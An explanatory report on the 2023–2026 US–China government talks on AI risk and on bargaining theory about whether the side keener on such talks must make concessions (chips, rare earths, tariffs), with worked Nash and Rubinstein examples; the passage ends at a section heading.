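# Unequal demand for US–China talks on AI risk, and the leverage it gives the less eager side

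## What are the US–China talks on AI risk, and what would it mean for one side to want them more?

US–China talks on AI risk are official meetings in which the two governments discuss dangers from advanced artificial intelligence (AI), such as misuse by terrorists or criminals, accidents, and the loss of human control over AI systems. By early December 2026, the talks had led to a few statements by leaders, a promise of regular dialogue and a plan for a direct warning line, but no treaty. The United States and China have the world's two strongest AI industries and compete hard in AI. Their governments also quarrel about tariffs, computer chips and minerals, often at the summits where they discuss AI.

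Experts from the two countries also meet unofficially. *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (Ruwitch, 2026) describes an informal network of these "track two" dialogues at think tanks and universities. The participants speak for themselves and cannot commit either government to anything, so the dialogues do not count as official talks on AI risk.

### The meetings so far

- November 2023, Woodside: Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, meeting near San Francisco, agreed that their governments would hold talks on the risks of advanced AI.
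- May 2024, Geneva: Officials held the first government-to-government dialogue on AI and, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, left without a joint statement or a cooperation project.
- November 2024, Lima: Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.
- 2025: The two governments held no formal discussion of AI risk, part of a silence of two years that *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* dates from the Geneva meeting.
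- May 2026, Beijing: President Donald Trump and Xi agreed to start a new government dialogue on AI.
- September 2026, Washington: During Xi's state visit the two sides agreed to hold the next round of that dialogue in November and to set up a channel for AI incidents, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported.
- November 2026, Shenzhen: Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).
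- December 2026, Miami: The two presidents plan to meet for the fourth time in the year at the mid-December summit of the G20, a group of large economies.

Most entries on this list are leaders' summits that also covered trade, Iran and many other topics. Officials met specifically to discuss AI in Geneva and again in September 2026, a few days before Xi arrived in Washington. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned session as the first US–China dialogue on AI under the Trump administration. China's commerce ministry made the narrower claim that it was the first AI dialogue within the two countries' regular trade consultations, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported.

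The main result of that month was the incident channel, a direct line for each government to warn the other of serious AI incidents. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that American officials had proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that nobody had made clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what a warning would contain. The two governments also use different terms. The White House calls the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and says both sides adopted it. Xinhua, China's state news agency, used "artificial intelligence" when it announced the same deal.

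On 10 November, two members of Trump's cabinet gave different impressions of how far the dialogue had come. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an audience in New York that the Shenzhen summit would advance it, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio spoke only of technical-level conversations, with nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026).

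The Shenzhen understanding seems to reach further than the Lima statement, which concerned only nuclear weapons, but it is hard to tell how much further. When Bessent described it in a television interview after the trip, he spoke of both "any military decisions" and "major military actions". A rule on any military decisions would cover almost everything an army does with AI, but one limited to major actions might leave out most of it.

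### What each government can offer or withhold

Washington controls China's access to advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools through export controls, which are rules that require a licence to sell them to China or rent it access to them. Developers need very large numbers of these chips to train and run AI models, so the rules directly affect how fast Chinese companies can advance. The US government can loosen or tighten the rules, or hold back a new measure it has ready. In November 2026, the best chip that Chinese buyers could get under licence was the H200, a second-tier product of the American company Nvidia. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, this time including chips that Chinese companies use in overseas data centres.

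Bessent said in the interview reported by AsiaOne that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because China was trying to build its own chip industry. If he is right, Washington could not expect much from China in return for more H200 licences, though it could expect more for licences to export better chips.

China's strongest means of pressure is its supply of rare earths, a group of metals that manufacturers need for magnets, motors and weapons. Beijing put export controls on them in 2025 in response to American tariffs, and supplies to the United States and other countries fell. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), China agreed in a trade deal that autumn to "effectively eliminate" those controls. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that almost a year later, despite this commitment, the White House was still working with Beijing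 to bring shipments back to what it called appropriate levels.

In 2026 the two governments worked on reducing tariffs, the taxes they charge on imports, for about $30 billion of goods in each direction. They also extended a truce in their trade war until 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The presidents did not finish the tariff deal at their Shenzhen summit. Analysts consulted for CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the unfinished deal and the new chip curbs to test the goodwill between the two governments.

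The same bargaining includes smaller items. China can buy American coal and farm goods, or stop the flow of chemicals that drug makers turn into fentanyl. Each president can also attend the other's summit or stay away. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) recorded that, after the Beijing meeting, the two countries promised to support each other as hosts, the United States of the G20 and China of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit.

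Either government can agree to a date for AI risk talks or let it slip, send senior or junior officials, and walk out of a dialogue that has begun. These choices have little effect on its finances or trade. Their effect on its safety depends on how useful the talks are and which dangers it expects to face if they stop.

Bessent handles both tariffs and AI. His counterpart in the September meetings was He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier; eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026) pictured him arriving for the talks. When the same people discuss tariffs and AI accidents in the same round of talks, they can trade concessions on one for concessions on the other without any special arrangement, though they may choose not to.

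### Who pays for a conversation?

A quarrel between neighbours is enough to explain the few terms diplomats use when one side wants talks more than the other. Ruth and Omar share an old brick wall that leans further every winter. If it falls, it could crush Ruth's greenhouse or Omar's shed. Ruth lies awake worrying about it and asks Omar to discuss it with her.

That makes Ruth the demandeur, the diplomatic word for the party that asks for a negotiation and from whom the other side therefore expects something in return. Omar answers that he could come on Saturday if Ruth lets him park his van on her drive. This is issue linkage, because he makes his conduct on one matter, the wall, depend on hers on another, the parking. If Ruth agrees, the parking space is a concession, meaning anything that a party gives up to obtain or keep the talks. She would also be making a concession, though one the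 rest of the street wouldn't notice, if she quietly dropped a plan to complain to the council about the van.

Suppose the two meet a few times, and then Omar refuses to come back until Ruth withdraws her objection to his loft extension. He is holding the talks hostage by suspending something she values to gain on a different issue. Ruth could have tried to prevent this at the start by proposing what diplomats call compartmentalization, agreeing to keep discussing the wall whatever happens about vans and lofts.

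All of this could happen even if Omar also wants the wall to be safe, for the sake of his shed. He may just have noticed that Ruth wants the conversation more than he does. This difference in how much each side values holding the talks is called asymmetric demand. It is separate from how much each side fears the danger. Omar might be more frightened than Ruth and still think talking to her is a waste of time.

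### A meeting, an agenda or a binding result

"Wanting talks" can mean at least three things. Ruth may want Omar to turn up, to discuss the foundations rather than the wall's history, or to sign a contract with a builder. Governments differ in the same way, and one that is eager to meet can be reluctant to commit to anything.

In the autumn of 2026, both governments said they wanted to meet. Bessent presented the dialogue as a guard against shared risks and misunderstandings between the two systems. On 28 September, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China was ready to keep talking to the United States about AI, according to Xinhua's Japanese-language report *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). Guo also called such exchanges part of building a stable relationship between the two countries, which is a reason to meet even if the talks make no progress on AI.

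The two governments' agendas only partly overlap. At Geneva each side pressed its own complaint. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to the export controls on chips. Before and after the Beijing summit of May 2026, officials again described the purpose of the talks differently. Bessent wanted to keep powerful models from non-state actors such as terrorists or criminal gangs. Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, spoke of a "race to the top" on safety, which could cover more subjects. By November Bessent's agenda also included exchanging methods for testing advanced models before their release.

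Chinese scholars, who do not speak for their government, have added conditions. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* collects several of them. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University considers a sweeping framework unrealistic and would start with narrow problems that both countries clearly share, for instance through technical exchanges on safety evaluation. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University favours exchanges on incident reporting and model evaluation, provided they run in both directions, and warns that China would not accept being fitted into review procedures defined by the United States alone. An American official who wants China to take part may therefore have to change the terms of the talks.

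The gap is widest over binding results. Trump told Fox News in May that he wanted some guardrails but that it was hard to agree on them with a competing country. In September he agreed to the incident channel, but said at about the same time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, wrote that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China, by contrast, wants a worldwide system of AI governance with the United Nations at its centre. At Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). But calling for coordination does not commit China to letting foreigners inspect its laboratories.

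Because of these differences, the roles can reverse within a single set of talks. Washington was the side asking when it proposed the alert system in September 2026. Beijing is asking for a UN-centred system of AI rules, which Washington can refuse. Knowing which government could win concessions for agreeing to meet would not help much in predicting which could win them for agreeing to a treaty, since a government has no reason to make concessions for a commitment it would rather avoid.

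### The claim

According to a common argument about bargaining, the side that values talks more will end up making concessions to get them. For talks on AI risk, the concession might be relaxing an export control, postponing a tariff or staying silent on an unrelated dispute. The more eager side could be either government, and it may have changed between 2023 and 2026.

The claim has a theoretical part and a factual part. The theoretical part is that when one side wants talks more, the other side gains leverage. This may be false, or true only under certain conditions. For example, Omar's demand for a parking space works if Ruth believes he would really stay away on Saturday, which she may doubt because his own shed stands under the same wall.

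The factual claim is that one government wanted the talks more and gave something up for them. The theory could be sound and still not apply here if Washington and Beijing were about equally keen, or if the keener one conceded nothing. A concession is also hard to identify. George Chen, a consultant whom Ng interviewed in Shenzhen, said that a farm trade deal would be easier to reach than one on AI or chips, and that it would help Trump at home after the Republican losses in the midterm elections. A tariff cut made in the same week as AI risk talks may therefore have been meant to help soybean growers rather than to secure the talks.

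## Why does wanting a negotiation more, or seeming to, weaken a negotiator?

The idea that the keener party is in a weaker position comes from outside diplomacy. In the 1930s the American sociologist Willard Waller studied dating among college students and observed that partners usually grow attached at different speeds. If the gap became too wide, he argued, the partner who cared less about keeping the relationship could dictate its terms and exploit the other. He called this the principle of least interest and acknowledged several earlier sources for it.

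Another American sociologist, Richard Emerson, later built a general account of power on much the same idea. According to UMSL's *A More Integrated Exchange Theory*, a set of university lecture notes, Emerson held that a person has power over someone who depends on them, and that this dependence is how much the dependent person would sacrifice to maintain the relationship. By that measure, Ruth's dependence on Omar is the largest favour she would do him to get him to talk about the wall. Emerson also expected unequal relationships to become more equal over time.

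### From couples to countries

The economist Albert Hirschman reached a similar conclusion about states in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). He pointed out that a country's gain from trade is also what it would lose if its partner stopped trading, so the more it gains, the more influence the partner has over it. One of his main cases was Nazi Germany's trade with eastern Europe. As Eichengreen (2026) describes it, Hirschman's "influence effect" means that a dominant state can arrange its trade so that a disruption hurts its partners more than itself.

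In *Power and Interdependence* (1977), the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye described asymmetrical interdependence, in which two countries need each other but one would lose more from a break. The less dependent country can try to turn that difference into influence. They also distinguished sensitivity from vulnerability. A country is sensitive if a change abroad hurts it quickly, and vulnerable if the harm continues after it has had time to adjust.

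For AI risk talks, vulnerability matters more. A government that loses an official dialogue might make up part of the loss through unofficial experts, its own tests of AI models, or talks with other countries. These are outside options, meaning things a side can do by itself or with others in place of a deal. The government depends on the dialogue only for what those options cannot replace.

Baldwin (1980), in *Interdependence and power*, complained that scholars often called a country dependent without saying on whom, or for what. The United States might depend on Saudi Arabia for oil, he wrote, but not for talks on limiting strategic arms. The same caution applies to recent measurements of trade power. Liu and Yang (2025), in *International Power*, built on Hirschman's work to measure how far countries can coerce each other by threatening to interrupt trade. They found that China has outsized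 influence over its trading partners and that the United States has less than its economic size would suggest, as Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025) reported. China's strength in trade need not make Washington any keener to discuss AI accidents, but it does give Beijing more to offer or withhold if the two governments bargain over trade and AI together.

Dependence creates only potential power, and Baldwin noted that the stronger side may never use it. Hirschman himself argued in 1978 that a dependent country could offset its weak position by caring more about the outcome. But influence can work without anyone trying to use it. Baldwin suggested that if Japan relied on Saudi oil, it might change its position on the Arab–Israeli dispute before any Saudi official asked. Similarly, a government anxious to keep a dialogue going could shelve a planned sanction,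 and neither side's records would show a demand for that concession.

### A price for the talks

These accounts explain why the keener side might give up more, but not how much more. In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), the mathematician John Nash offered a way to calculate it. He considered two people who could both gain by cooperating but had to agree on how, and gave trade between two nations as one example. He measured each person's gains from what they would have without cooperation, which economists now call the disagreement point.

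He then set four conditions for a solution. The two should not settle on a bargain if another would leave both of them better off. If their positions are exactly alike, they should gain equally. If they would choose a certain bargain from a long list, they should still choose it after some of the others are removed. And because the scale on which anyone measures satisfaction is arbitrary, changing the scale should not change the bargain they choose. Nash proved that the only rule that meets all four conditions is to choose the bargain with the largest product of the two gains.

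Suppose that two governments, A and B, could hold AI risk talks. Either of them could be Washington or Beijing. The talks are worth 10 to A and 4 to B, so V_A = 10 and V_B = 4, and without talks both get 0. A can also make a concession on some other issue. The concession is worth t to B and costs A k times as much. Under Nash's rule the two governments choose t to maximize

(V_A − kt)(V_B + t).

The product stops rising when V_A − kt equals k(V_B + t), and therefore

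t = (V_A − kV_B) / 2k.

If A loses exactly as much from the concession as B gains, then k is 1, A makes a concession worth 3, and both end up with 7. The first unit A gives up would lower its gain by a tenth but raise B's by a quarter. Under Nash's rule, A keeps conceding until one more unit would lower its gain by the same fraction as it would raise B's, which happens when both have 7.

| Cost to A per unit of benefit to B (k) | Worth of the concession to B (t) | Cost to A | What A keeps | What B gets |
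|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 9 | 4.5 |
| 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 4 |

The concession shrinks quickly as A has to give up more for each unit B receives. At k = 2, giving B one unit takes away a fifth of A's gain and adds a quarter to B's, which leaves room for only a small concession. At k = 2.5, the two fractions are equal from the start, so A concedes nothing. Oddly, the table also shows that A keeps more when the only concession it can make is a wasteful one.

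The formula is easier to interpret as t = ½(V_A/k − V_B). V_A/k is the largest concession A would make for the talks, measured by its value to B. A's concession, t, is half the difference between that and what B gains from talking. A government can therefore want talks very much and still be willing to concede little, if giving up anything the other side wants would hurt it badly. It may also be willing to make concessions on soybeans but not on chips.

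A side concedes less for talks when it has a better alternative to them. If A could get 4 without talks, say by improving its own defences against terrorists who misuse AI, it would gain only 6 from talks. With k at 1, its concession would fall from 3 to 1.

A greater shared danger can reduce the concession A makes to B. Suppose a serious accident makes the talks worth 2 more to each government. At k = 1 the concession stays at 3, because it depends only on the difference between the two values. At k = 2 it falls from 0.5 to zero, because B now has more reasons of its own to attend, while conceding is no easier for A than before.

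### Paying in chips

Nash illustrated his rule with two men, Bill and Jack, who barter without money. Bill gets Jack's pen, toy and knife in exchange for a book, a whip, a bat and a ball. The pen alone is worth 10 to Bill and only 1 to Jack. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and 1 to Jack, while the box, which Bill keeps, is worth 4 to him and 1 to Jack. In the notation used for A and B, the ball has a k of 2 and the box a k of 4. Bill gains so much from the whole trade that he will give up the ball even though it loses half its value when it changes hands, but the box would lose too much.

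Advanced chips are more like the ball and the box than the parking space on Ruth's drive. Ruth loses little by letting Omar use the space, and it saves him a nightly search for a spot, so its k is low. When a government sells chips to a rival, it gives up part of its lead in AI, and the rival may use the chips in ways that threaten it. If Washington values that part of its lead more than Beijing values the chips, k is above 1. The money that American companies earn from the sales lowers k, but nobody can measure either effect precisely.

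The value of a concession also depends on how much the receiver wants it. If Bessent is right about why Chinese companies ordered few H200s, Washington could give up a lot by selling that chip relative to what China gained, even if the chip posed only a modest risk to American security. Better chips would be worth more to China, but Washington would also give up more by selling them. If Beijing were the keener side, it would face a similar problem with rare earths, because each loosening of its controls would weaken its main means of pressure.

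Chip concessions are also hard to make in small amounts. When k is 2, Nash's rule ranks making no concession above making any concession worth more than 1 to B. A government that could offer only a whole class of chips or none might therefore offer none, and make its concessions, if any, on tariffs or farm purchases.

This result protects A only if both sides bargain as Nash assumed. Even at k = 2, A would rather make a concession that gains B almost 5 and loses A almost 10 than go without the talks. If B could convince A that its offer was final, B could get a concession worth nearly that much.

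The economist Thomas Schelling studied how bargainers make such offers believable in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He argued that a bargainer can gain by giving up the freedom to retreat, as long as the other side knows. If a parliament has forbidden its negotiators to make a certain concession, the other side has little reason to press for it, however much the negotiators want a deal. By the same reasoning, a government that cares little about the talks may get nothing for attending if everyone expects it to attend anyway. Schelling's argument weakens the simple principle of least interest, because the side that can tie its own hands may do better than the side that cares less.

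### The cost of being in a hurry

Nash's calculation doesn't account for time. Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, added it by having two players take turns proposing how to divide a pie. If the other player accepts, the game ends; if not, that player makes the next proposal. Delay makes the pie worth less to them, and a discount factor, written δ, measures how much less. With a δ of 0.95, a slice in the next round is worth 95% as much as the same slice now.

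Player 1 proposes first and has to offer player 2 just enough to make waiting pointless. If x is player 1's share when proposing and y is player 2's share when proposing, then 1 − x = δ₂y. Player 2 would reason in the same way one round later, so 1 − y = δ₁x. Together these equations give the first proposer a share of

(1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂).

When both players have a discount factor of 0.95, the first proposer gets 0.51 of the pie. If the proposer's own factor falls to 0.8 and the other player's stays at 0.95, the proposer's share drops to 0.21. If the impatient player has to wait for the other's proposal, that share is 0.17. Impatience therefore lowers a player's share far more than proposing first raises it. Ray's lecture notes, *Binding Agreements I* (2006), set out the same game. When the two players are equally patient, the first proposer's share is 1/(1 + δ), where δ is their common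 discount factor, so the advantage of going first almost disappears as δ approaches 1.

Rubinstein also considered players who lose a fixed amount, rather than a percentage, with each round of delay. In that case, if the first proposer loses even slightly less per round than the other player, the first proposer gets the whole pie.

Impatience is easy to confuse with need. Under Nash's rule, a government concedes more because the talks would bring it a large gain, whether they happen this year or next. In Rubinstein's model, it concedes more because it is less willing to wait. The political scientist R. Harrison Wagner noted in *Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence* (1988) that the less needy bargainer may still be the more impatient one. A president who wants an announcement before an election could be in that position, as could the host of a summit, who has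 a fixed date and journalists waiting for a result.

### Why hide eagerness?

Nash assumed that each bargainer knows exactly what the other wants. Governments have to guess, so how eager a government seems matters separately from how eager it is.

Suppose A would make a concession worth 8 to get the talks if it is eager, but only one worth 3 if it is not, and B does not know which is the case. B can make a single demand, and if A refuses, there are no talks. A would accept a demand for 3 either way, but would accept a demand for 8 only if it is eager. If B thinks A is eager with probability p, demanding 8 gains B 8p on average, so B should demand 8 when 8p is more than 3, which is when p is above 0.375.

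B also loses if the talks fail. If the talks are worth 4 to B, a demand for 3 secures a total of 7, while a demand for 8 brings 12 with probability p and nothing otherwise. B should then ask for 8 only if p is above 7/12, or about 0.58. If the talks were worth 10 to B, the threshold would rise to about 0.72. The more a government wants the talks, the surer it must be of the other's eagerness before it risks a high demand.

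Near the threshold, a small signal can greatly increase what A has to concede. Suppose that B puts the chance that A is eager at 0.55 and plans to ask for 3. One enthusiastic speech by A's president raises B's estimate to 0.6, and B asks for 8. A now has to make a concession worth 5 more to B, though it wants the talks no more than it did before the speech. A government that expects this will tend to hide its interest. It may let the other side make the proposal, describe a meeting as routine, or leave an invitation unanswered for a few weeks.

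B knows this, so it has reason to doubt A's apparent lack of enthusiasm, and words alone may not convince it. To look lukewarm, an eager government may have to risk losing the talks it wants, for example by letting a date pass without agreeing to another. If both governments are eager and hide it, each may wait for an invitation that the other is too cautious to send.

Talks can also fail because B guesses wrong. If B thinks there is a 70% chance that A is eager, it should demand a concession of 8. In the 30% of cases where A is not eager, A refuses, even though both sides would have preferred talks with a concession of 3 to no talks. An observer who saw the talks collapse might conclude that neither government cared about them.

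One-sided uncertainty about patience can help an impatient side even more, if it can hide its impatience. *One-Sided Uncertainty and Delay in Reputational Bargaining* considers a player who does not know whether her opponent is patient or impatient. In the simplest version, where each player has a small chance of being someone who never changes an opening demand, the uninformed player gets almost exactly what she would get against an opponent known to be patient. With the discount factors used above, an impatient player who could hide his impatience would keep roughly half of the pie instead of a sixth when the other proposes first. Offers can continue in this game, unlike in the example with a single demand of 8, so an impatient player can gain by holding out as a patient one would.

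### When does agreeing to talk look weak?

The fear of showing eagerness is strongest in war. In *The Costs of Conversation* (2019), the political scientist Oriana Skylar Mastro argues that leaders considering direct talks with an enemy weigh whether the enemy will see their willingness as weakness and how it could respond if it did. A belligerent that expects the enemy to escalate or prolong the war will refuse to talk or will set conditions. It becomes willing to talk only when it is confident that it has shown it can hold out, so the offer will not look weak, and that the enemy will not escalate in response.

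Her case studies cover China in the Korean War, China and India in their 1962 border war, and North Vietnam in its war with the United States. Reiter, Parameswaran and colleagues (2019) discuss these cases with her in a journal roundtable under the book's title. Between 1965 and 1968, the United States tried over two thousand times to open unconditional talks with North Vietnam, sometimes stopping its bombing while it waited for an answer. North Vietnam refused because its leaders feared that accepting would look weak and bring more American attacks.

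In January 1968 North Vietnam and its allies launched the Tet Offensive, a wave of attacks on cities and towns across South Vietnam. The offensive was a military disaster for them, but it turned many Americans against the war. On 31 March President Lyndon Johnson announced that he would end the bombing of most of North Vietnam and seek a diplomatic solution. Hanoi responded positively three days later. By Mastro's account, Hanoi could now talk at little risk because it had shown its resilience and because American politics had made further escalation harder.

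The Vietnam case does not fully fit the idea that the party asking for talks is the weaker one. Washington asked repeatedly because it was so strong that it had little to fear from looking keen, while Hanoi, with much less military power, was reluctant. The bombing pauses also show that a concession may fail to secure even a first meeting if the other side thinks attending is itself dangerous.

The war between China and India followed the same pattern. China, the stronger side, offered talks without preconditions before and during the fighting. India, whose army was collapsing, insisted that Chinese troops withdraw first. Mastro attributes the difference to China's confidence that it could show its strength and that India could not escalate in the short war Beijing had planned.

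In the example with A and B, suppose that B fears looking weak, and that this fear lowers its expected gain from talks from 4 to 2. With k at 1, A's concession rises from 3 to 4, because A now has to compensate B for part of that loss. B would get the larger concession even if its reluctance were sincere and not a bargaining tactic.

Mastro's main cases all come from wars, so her findings may not fully apply to AI risk talks. A government that seems too eager to discuss AI accidents does not expect to be attacked for it. At worst, the other side may press harder on tariffs, chips or the agenda. Patricia Kim, one of the reviewers, thought the worry about looking weak was universal and cited the 2019 US–China trade war. Mastro agreed that this worry could matter in peacetime but suspected that domestic politics matters more the further a situation is from war. If so, a president might avoid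 looking eager mainly to escape criticism at home.

Dan Reiter raised a more basic doubt in the roundtable. Even if leaders believe that agreeing to talk conveys weakness, their opponents may not draw that conclusion. He wondered whether the belief was the diplomatic equivalent of an urban myth and suggested that historians and experimenters test it. Leaders who hold the belief will hide their interest in talks whether or not it is true. But showing interest weakens their bargaining position only if the other government notices and demands more.

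Mastro had some evidence that leaders treat the decision to talk as serious in itself. In the internal discussions she studied from before negotiations began, leaders debated whether to talk far more often than they debated what they might gain from talks. She accepted, though, that failing to agree on terms probably did more to cause long wars than refusing to meet.

### Wagner's objection

Even if B has the stronger bargaining position, it may not be able to get a concession on a different issue. Wagner raised this objection to the literature on asymmetrical interdependence, using bargaining theory to show that a country does not gain political influence over its trading partner merely because it depends less on the relationship.

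Suppose a large country buys copper from a small one that badly needs the sales. The large country can use its advantage to get the copper cheaply. If it then wants the small country's vote at the United Nations as well, it has to give something back, perhaps by paying more for the copper. The two will make that exchange only if both prefer it to bargaining about copper alone. Whether they do depends on what the vote and the money are worth to each of them and not, according to Wagner, on which country needs the trade more or by how much.

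In the 1930s, Germany paid more than world market prices for eastern Europe's exports, and some readers of Hirschman took this to mean that it had simply bought its influence there. Hirschman denied that such subsidies were necessary. Wagner's reasoning supports the readers. It also implies that a large state that already uses its tariffs to take as much as it can from trade has no trade influence left to use for political ends.

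AI risk talks have their own terms to bargain over, just as a copper sale has a price. The keener government can accept the other's list of topics, drop a complaint from the agenda or travel to the other's capital. Suppose A loses 1 for every 1 that B gains from such concessions, but 2 for every 1 that B gains from chips. A can then give B the same gain while losing less itself by conceding on the terms of the talks, so it concedes 3 on them and keeps its chips. Even if A could concede only 1 this way, leaving A with 9 and B with 5, adding chips would not improve the bargain under Nash's rule.

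So the eager side may still make concessions, but critics who look only at export controls could miss them. Critics would have to check who chose the subjects, who sent the more senior officials and which complaints disappeared from the agenda.

Wagner's argument is weaker when the terms of the talks leave little to concede. The price of copper can move by a cent, but a first meeting on AI accidents either takes place or does not. Both governments may also refuse to discuss certain systems, whatever they are offered, to protect military secrets. If A cannot offer concessions within the talks, it has to offer them on another issue, and unequal demand matters again. With the values of 10 and 4, a concession on chips becomes part of the bargain whenever k is below 2.5.

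Wagner, like Nash, also assumed that each side knows what the other wants. He did not rule out that a government could misjudge the other's eagerness and so demand or concede too much. His model had only two countries, and he expected unequal dependence to matter even less in a world of many, because countries can form other economic and political coalitions. Such alternatives help less in AI risk talks. A small copper exporter can look for another buyer, but no third country can promise to warn Washington about an accident in a Chinese laboratory, or Beijing about one in an American laboratory.

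## When can safety talks be held hostage, and has it worked?

If there is little to concede in the terms of the talks themselves, the less eager side has to seek its gain on another issue, either by proposing a trade or by making a threat. A threat is much harder to believe, but the two can look the same from outside because either may end with one government attending a meeting and the other giving up something unrelated.

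### Trades and threats across issues

Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, observed that most well-publicized attempts at issue linkage up to then seemed to have come from governments that were strong on one issue and wanted to use that strength on others. They added that linkage can also benefit both sides. Suppose a fishing treaty would make one country better off by 5 and its neighbour worse off by 2, while an aviation treaty would make the neighbour better off by 5 and the first country worse off by 2. Each treaty fails alone because one country would lose by it, but if they sign both, each gains 3.

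Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, found that adding an issue can create room for a deal, help one side take more, or destroy a deal that was within reach. Suppose AI risk talks are worth 10 to one government and 4 to the other. If the second government insists on settling a territorial dispute in the same package, and any settlement would leave the first 12 worse off, the first will refuse the package and both will lose talks they wanted.

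In *Why Collaborate?* (1980), the political scientist Ernst Haas distinguished tactical linkage, in which a negotiator joins unrelated issues to gain leverage, from substantive linkage, in which shared knowledge persuades both sides that the issues are connected. Demanding soybean purchases in return for talks on AI accidents would be tactical. Chips are harder to classify. A negotiator could argue in good faith that talks on the dangers of powerful models should cover who gets the chips to train them, but the other side might still see this as a bid for leverage.

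Another political scientist, Kenneth Oye, divided linkages into exchange, extortion and explanation in *Economic Discrimination and Political Exchange* (1992), based on what a party would do if it got nothing. If Omar would rather watch football on Saturday than discuss the wall, but comes because Ruth lets him use her drive, that is exchange. If he wants the wall mended and would happily come, but says he will stay away unless he gets the drive, that is extortion, because staying away would hurt him too. If he tells Ruth he is staying away because he thinks talking is pointless, and asks for nothing, that is explanation.

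In the strict sense, a government holds talks hostage through extortion, by threatening to stay away from talks it would prefer to attend. That preference makes the threat hard to believe. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) defines a threat in just this way, as a declaration that one will do something one would clearly prefer not to do when the time came. A government that sees no use in the talks and wants compensation for attending is charging a fee, and its refusal is easy to believe because it would otherwise stay away.

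Outsiders often cannot tell whether a government that withholds safety talks is trying to extort concessions or finds the talks useless, because they cannot see how much it privately values them. A government that is trying to extort concessions therefore has a reason to pretend it finds the talks useless.

### Would the government really walk out?

Suppose A and B hold AI risk talks, and B threatens to suspend them for twelve months unless A makes a concession on another issue. The concession would be worth 6 to B, and B would lose 0.2 for each month without talks. A refuses, and B has to decide whether to carry out the threat.

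Let p be the chance that A gives in during the suspension, W the worth of the concession to B, c B's loss per month and T the number of months. Suspension pays only if

pW > cT.

If B puts the chance at 0.3, it can expect to gain 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 and lose 12 × 0.2 = 2.4 by stopping the talks, so it would do better by 0.6 if it kept talking. A can work this out too, so A should not believe the threat and has no reason to concede anything.

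The threat would become believable if the chance of success rose above 0.4, if the concession were worth more than 8, or if B's monthly loss fell below 0.15. The chance that A gives in early, sparing B the remaining months, does not make suspension worthwhile if A is equally likely to give in during any month. A 30% chance over a year is then about 2.9% a month, so B gains an average of 0.18 and loses 0.2 in each month of suspension, however long it plans to hold out.

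B may suspend talks for reasons unrelated to this concession, such as making its next threat more believable. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, described this motive using the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. In a single game, fear of the crash encourages both to swerve. If they expect to play again, a driver may refuse to swerve now so that the other will swerve later. Similarly, A may refuse a small concession because granting it would invite another demand. Repetition can therefore make suspensions more common and concessions rarer. It matters less to leaders who care little about later rounds, such as politicians in their final term, an example Oye gave.

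B's leaders may also gain at home by showing anger. If r stands for everything B gets from the suspension apart from the concession, the condition becomes

pW + r > cT.

In the example, an r of just over 0.6 is enough to make the threat believable. So a government facing an angry public is more dangerous to its partner in the talks than one that weighs only the concession. It may also be harder to buy off, since a payment from A would not give B's public what it wants.

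Even a believable threat may fail, because A may lose more by conceding than by going without talks. Suppose A loses 0.5 for each month without talks, or 6 over the year, and the concession is worth 6 to B. If conceding hurts A half as much as it helps B, A loses only 3 and is better off conceding. If it hurts A twice as much as it helps B, as might be true of advanced chips, A would lose 12 and should let B walk out.

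A also has to believe that conceding will bring the talks back and keep them going. If the talks are worth 0.5 a month to A, giving up 3 is worthwhile only if it secures at least six months of them. If B is likely to return with a new demand in the spring, A should refuse the first one. The two could reduce this problem by spreading the concession over instalments as the talks proceed. Oye suggested dividing large deals, such as thirty billion dollars for a billion barrels of oil, in this way so that neither party would gain much by cheating on any single delivery.

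Governments sometimes hand over hostages on purpose. A country that stations troops on an ally's dangerous border gives the ally a reason to trust it, because an attack would hurt both countries. But, as Oye pointed out, the ally can also exploit that vulnerability. Similarly, if one government came to rely on the other's warnings through the incident channel and neglected its own means of detecting accidents, it would show its commitment to cooperation but also give the other government something valuable to withhold.

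### When both sides share the danger

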